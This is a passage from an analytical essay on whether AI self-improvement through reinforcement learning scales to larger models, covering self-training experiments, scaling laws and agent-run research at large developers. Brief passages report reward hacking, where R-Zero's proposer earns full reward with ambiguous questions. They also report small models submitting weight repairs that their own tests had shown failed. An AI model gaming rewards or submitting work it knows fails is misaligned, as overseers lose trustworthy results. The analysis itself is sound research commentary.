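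| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 40.1% → 53.3% | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% | 16.0% → 19.2% | 3.2 |

Among the Qwen models, the average gain grows with size only because the mathematics gain does. The programming gains of 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points show no trend. The 14B model also started lower in mathematics than the 7B model, which is odd for a larger model of the same series and suggests that the first test understated its ability. If it had started at the 7B model's 23.9% and its final score were unchanged, its average gain would have been 11.4 points, exceeding the 7B model's by 1.2 points instead of 3.0.

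Tests resembling the training exercises are a better sign that size matters, because on them the 3B model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps while the larger two continued. But the 8B Llama model gained less than the 3B Qwen model. When Liu, Jin and colleagues ran Absolute Zero to compare it with SPICE, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 4.9 points and Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.5, while the larger OctoThinker model gained more than the smaller one.

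Qi and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on logic puzzles, using either the model's own judgements or the true answers. In the version with revision, the model also criticized and rewrote its rejected solutions. These are the scores after one round of training:

| Gemma 3 | Before | Own judgements | Own judgements and revision | True answers | Share of the true-answer gain that revision achieved |
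| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The second column of results shows the best of four voting thresholds. With the other three, the 1B model got worse. Its revisions often turned right solutions into wrong ones.

The paper reports that the self-trained 12B model reached 98.5% of the performance it achieved with true answers, but this figure includes the 47.5% of puzzles that the model could already solve. Self-training produced 87% of the gain that true answers did. This doesn't show that a 12B model hardly needs true answers, because one round with them on puzzles with two or three people added only 6.1 points to the 12B model, compared with 15.6 to the 4B model, so self-training had less to match. A second round with true answers, on harder puzzles, took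 the 4B model to 53.3%. With such a round, the 12B model might also have gone well beyond the 53.6% it reached after one round.

Fan and colleagues asked models to rewrite their own weights and to repair a damaged copy of themselves. They used four sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Model | Code that ran | Tests of its own edits | Own weights | Damaged copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 10% | 0 | No edit | No edit |
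| 4B | 88% | 17 | Withdrew edits that had broken it | 0% → 0% |
| 9B | 63% | 18 | 47.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 27B | 88% | 15 | 57.2% → 58.3% | 0% → 33.0% |

The code and test figures are for sessions on the model's own weights. In later sessions, the 27B model improved itself by up to 6.6 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-improve emerges with scale.

The repair task supports this better than the self-improvement task does. In its first session on its own weights, the 27B model had the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer as the smaller models. Testing was slow, so it ran only five tests, and it withdrew its edit. It first improved itself in a second session, where a 4,096-token limit left time for more tests. Under the 16,384-token limit, none of the four model sizes improved itself.

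Each of the smaller models also had only one session on its own weights. In eight later sessions, the 27B model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. A smaller model with the same success rate would have a 62.5% chance of failing in its only session. Still, bad luck alone doesn't explain why the 4B and 9B models submitted repairs after their own tests had shown that the repaired copy solved nothing.

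### How a 0.8-billion-parameter model succeeded

Self-WSP's 0.8B model is smaller than all four of these, yet its best version scored 62.2% on GSM8K, up from 11.8%. It had a much easier job. Ling and colleagues let it choose from seven operations and forced its proposals into a valid format, whereas the 2B model in the other experiment had to write Python, and 90% of its code failed to run. A fixed program also discarded the 0.8B model's edits when they didn't help on practice questions. The 9B model had no such check and submitted the edit that cut its score to 0%.

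The 0.8B model's main fault, leaving answers unfinished, was unusually easy to repair. Even a single random edit, the best of 352, raised its GSM8K score to 22.3%. The 62.2% score comes from a selected run. Of the 24 runs that started from the original model and were given its layers in order, 11 gained more than 23 points on validation questions and 13 gained less than 10.

To isolate the effect of the editor's ability, one can keep the edited model the same and change the editor. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the best edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made to the same 0.8B model scored 66.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH-500. The small model's own edits reached 62.2% and 32.2%. A far stronger editor therefore helped little on GSM8K but a lot on MATH-500. (GPT-6 Astra could also analyse the weights freely in Python, so its tools explain part of the difference.)

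The model size at which self-editing starts to work depends on how much of the job the surrounding program does. A model with 0.8 billion parameters can succeed with enough outside selection, but a 9-billion-parameter model was too small in the sessions that Fan and colleagues ran, where it had to diagnose the fault, write the code and judge the result itself.

### Forecasting a long run from a short one

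Three or four model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Research on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computing, uses many more measurements. For reinforcement learning, the most thorough study of computing is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted this curve:

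$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_C is the share of attempts that succeed after using an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, the fit gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. With this B, the model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 76% at twice that compute, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times. The researchers fitted the curve to the part of the run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores followed the forecast closely. Three repetitions of a shorter run suggested an error of about 0.02 in A.

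Such a forecast depends on the formula used. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the same stretch of the run and at 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. Only the S-shaped curve gave nearly the same ceiling in both fits.

These forecasts apply to one model, one set of training problems and one training recipe. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. When Khatri and colleagues changed the recipe, the ceiling often changed. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it but slowed early progress, so the recipe that leads in a short run can end up worse. A different model needs its own curve. The much larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning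 compute.

Most experiments on self-improvement are too short to fit a curve of progress against compute. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fit because early progress doesn't follow the curve reliably. In SEAL, a model learned to write its own training text over two rounds, which together took about 24 GPU-hours.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked for a law that covers different sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured the loss L, which here is simply the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. For a model with N parameters and an amount of computing C,

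$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The number k is the learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, ten times as much compute would multiply the share of wrong answers by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, lowering it from 60% to 48%, for example. In the second formula, k grows with model size. It is half of K_max for a model with N₀ parameters, 75% of K_max for one with 3N₀, and 90% for one with 9N₀.

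Tan and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion parameters and correctly forecast the learning efficiency of the 72B model. The same formula, with refitted constants, also described Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is the best evidence that small runs can help predict how larger models learn. But k gives only the slope of the line, and forecasting the actual score also requires its height, E(N), which differs between models. Efficiency grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same compute, the 32B model was at first ahead of the 72B model because it could take more training steps.

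The two laws differ in the long run. Under Tan and colleagues' formula, a model with unlimited computing would eventually make no mistakes, while the S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with another formula, which has no ceiling and adds the same number of points with every doubling of computing. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing.

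Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost identical. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while a run on mathematics and programming began to level off. The first half of training therefore didn't show whether a ceiling was near. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average of all tests stayed accurate up to about twice the compute, but those for programming and planning were less reliable.

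In all three studies, people supplied the problems and a program checked the answers. None of these laws describes a loop in which the model writes its own tasks or rewards itself, because in such a loop the training data changes as the model changes. Their curves also never decline, whereas R-Zero's scores fell after some rounds.

### What carries over to larger models

A single small experiment can refute a general claim, regardless of what happens in larger models. The Qwen model gained 21.4 points with rewards assigned by coin toss, so rewards don't have to be informative to raise a model's score. Small experiments can also show that a mechanism exists. Tiny models trained on a puzzle game showed that reinforcement learning can make a rare action common, though this may matter more or less in a larger model.

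Some results carry over to larger models because they follow from the training formula. With GRPO, a model of any size learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. How often this happens varies with the model's strength, since a stronger model has fewer problems where every attempt fails and more where every attempt succeeds.

R-Zero's proposer can earn the full reward by writing an ambiguous question, and a very capable model could do the same. An experiment on a small model shows that training can push a model to exploit this loophole, but not how often a larger model would. A larger model may write fewer faulty questions by accident, but it may also be better at finding what the reward fails to check.

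The need for controls is the lesson from small models that applies most directly to larger ones. Random rewards can raise a 7B model's score by 21 points, so a claim about a model a hundred times larger also needs a run with random rewards, or some other way to rule out that the gain would have appeared without a meaningful reward. The larger model's gain may be real, but a higher score isn't enough to show it.

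### Ceilings, thresholds and growth rates

The point at which a small model stops improving doesn't show where larger ones will stop. It doesn't even establish the small model's own limit, since a change in numerical precision raised the ceiling of an 8B model by 9 points. Self-reward makes predictions about larger models even less certain, because the quality of the training depends on the model's own judgement. Gemma's self-training came closer to training with true answers as the model grew, so the 4B model's ceiling is a poor guide to the 12B model's. This trend may not continue, however, as Qi and colleagues found that even the 27B Gemma had trouble verifying solutions.

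Qi and colleagues also suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles before its judgements are good enough to train on. But the 1B model started at 7.8% and the 4B model at 31.0%, with no Gemma model in between, so the data would fit a threshold anywhere in that range or a gradual change. They point out that other methods have improved models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

Growth rates are the hardest to infer. Absolute Zero's gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points support different estimates for a 72B model. If each doubling of size adds the same number of points, a line through the smallest and largest models gives a gain of 21 points at 72B. If each doubling multiplies the gain by the same factor, the result is 32 points. Both curves pass within 1.2 points of the 7B model's gain, so the data don't show which is right. The gain could also stop growing after 14B. These figures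 don't measure compounding, because they compare different models after one training run each, not successive generations of one model.

Results from one model family may not hold for another. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. On AIME 2025, training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts for one model and lowered it for the other. Only the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family. Still, a trend across several sizes of Qwen could partly reflect how Alibaba prepared each size.

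The tasks are narrow as well. Tan and colleagues trained only on mathematics and found small gains in programming and science, but the larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. The logic puzzles of Qi and colleagues may be an unusually favourable case for self-training. When they trained on open-ended reasoning questions, the 4B Gemma gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500. The 12B version without self-training scored 9.8 points higher than the untrained 4B model, about six times that gain.

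Small models can also inherit skills from larger ones, which makes their progress harder to interpret. The 1.5B model in NVIDIA's long training runs had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and part of its later gain may have come from using those skills more reliably. Developers of the strongest models can't count on this because, as Zhao and colleagues note, there is no stronger model to learn from. Self-improvement might therefore work less well in the strongest models than experiments on small models suggest. Better judgement in those models could have the opposite effect, and none of these experiments shows which effect would be larger.

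### Evidence from large developers

Most evidence from larger systems is not about a model training on its own attempts. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes an automated research project at Amazon in which AI agents spent several weeks improving a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters for a public reasoning competition run by NVIDIA. A model of that size is at the top of the small range, but earlier public demonstrations of automated research on training had used models with about 124 million parameters.

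In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same code and base model. They changed the training data and settings, ran the training, fixed errors and reported their results. Another agent used the reports to decide what the next eight should try.

| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (people's starting version) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
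| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries. The project used the leaderboard after every round to guide the search, so 0.86 may slightly overstate how well the model would do on new problems. The gains shrank from 0.02 in each of the first two rounds to 0.01 in each of the last two.

In round three, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mostly by improving on one type of problem, while the leaderboard score barely moved. The next plan was to accept lower internal scores if the leaderboard score improved. The designers had already prepared for a misleading score by writing fixed rules for the planning agent, which made the leaderboard authoritative and the gap between the two scores a signal to watch. Shi and colleagues nevertheless present the new plan as a discovery,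 because the system noticed that its own measure had become misleading. The agents did work out which type of problem was misleading them.

Small research projects don't predict research on larger models well. Training a model with 124 million parameters takes minutes, so an agent can repeat a run to check whether a gain was luck. At 30 billion parameters, each repeat takes much longer, so an agent that succeeds by trying everything at the small scale would have to choose its experiments much more carefully. Shi and colleagues also ran their system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they had no human result to compare with and claim only that the process finished.

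The Nemotron model received the training but did none of this research. Every round started from the original version, so no improved model helped produce the next one. The plan carried over between rounds, accumulating a list of useful settings and dead ends.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

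These success rates rose a lot in seven months, but they don't measure how much faster research gets done. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. The real figure could be lower, because experiments take time to run and people have to check the results, or higher, because agents can help with tasks they can't finish alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. The two reports are compatible, since agents can complete many more tasks while the slowest parts of the work still limit its overall speed.

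Neither report addresses whether the gains from a model's own reinforcement-learning loop compound. In that loop, the model's attempts, judgements or tasks change its own weights, whereas in the developers' research, finished models write code, monitor training runs and analyse results for later models. Research could therefore speed up even if every training run levels off, because people and agents can start the next run with better data, a larger model or a better recipe. One example is the change in numerical precision that raised the 8B model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If an agent had proposed that change, AI would have improved AI training, but the model being trained would not have contributed to it.
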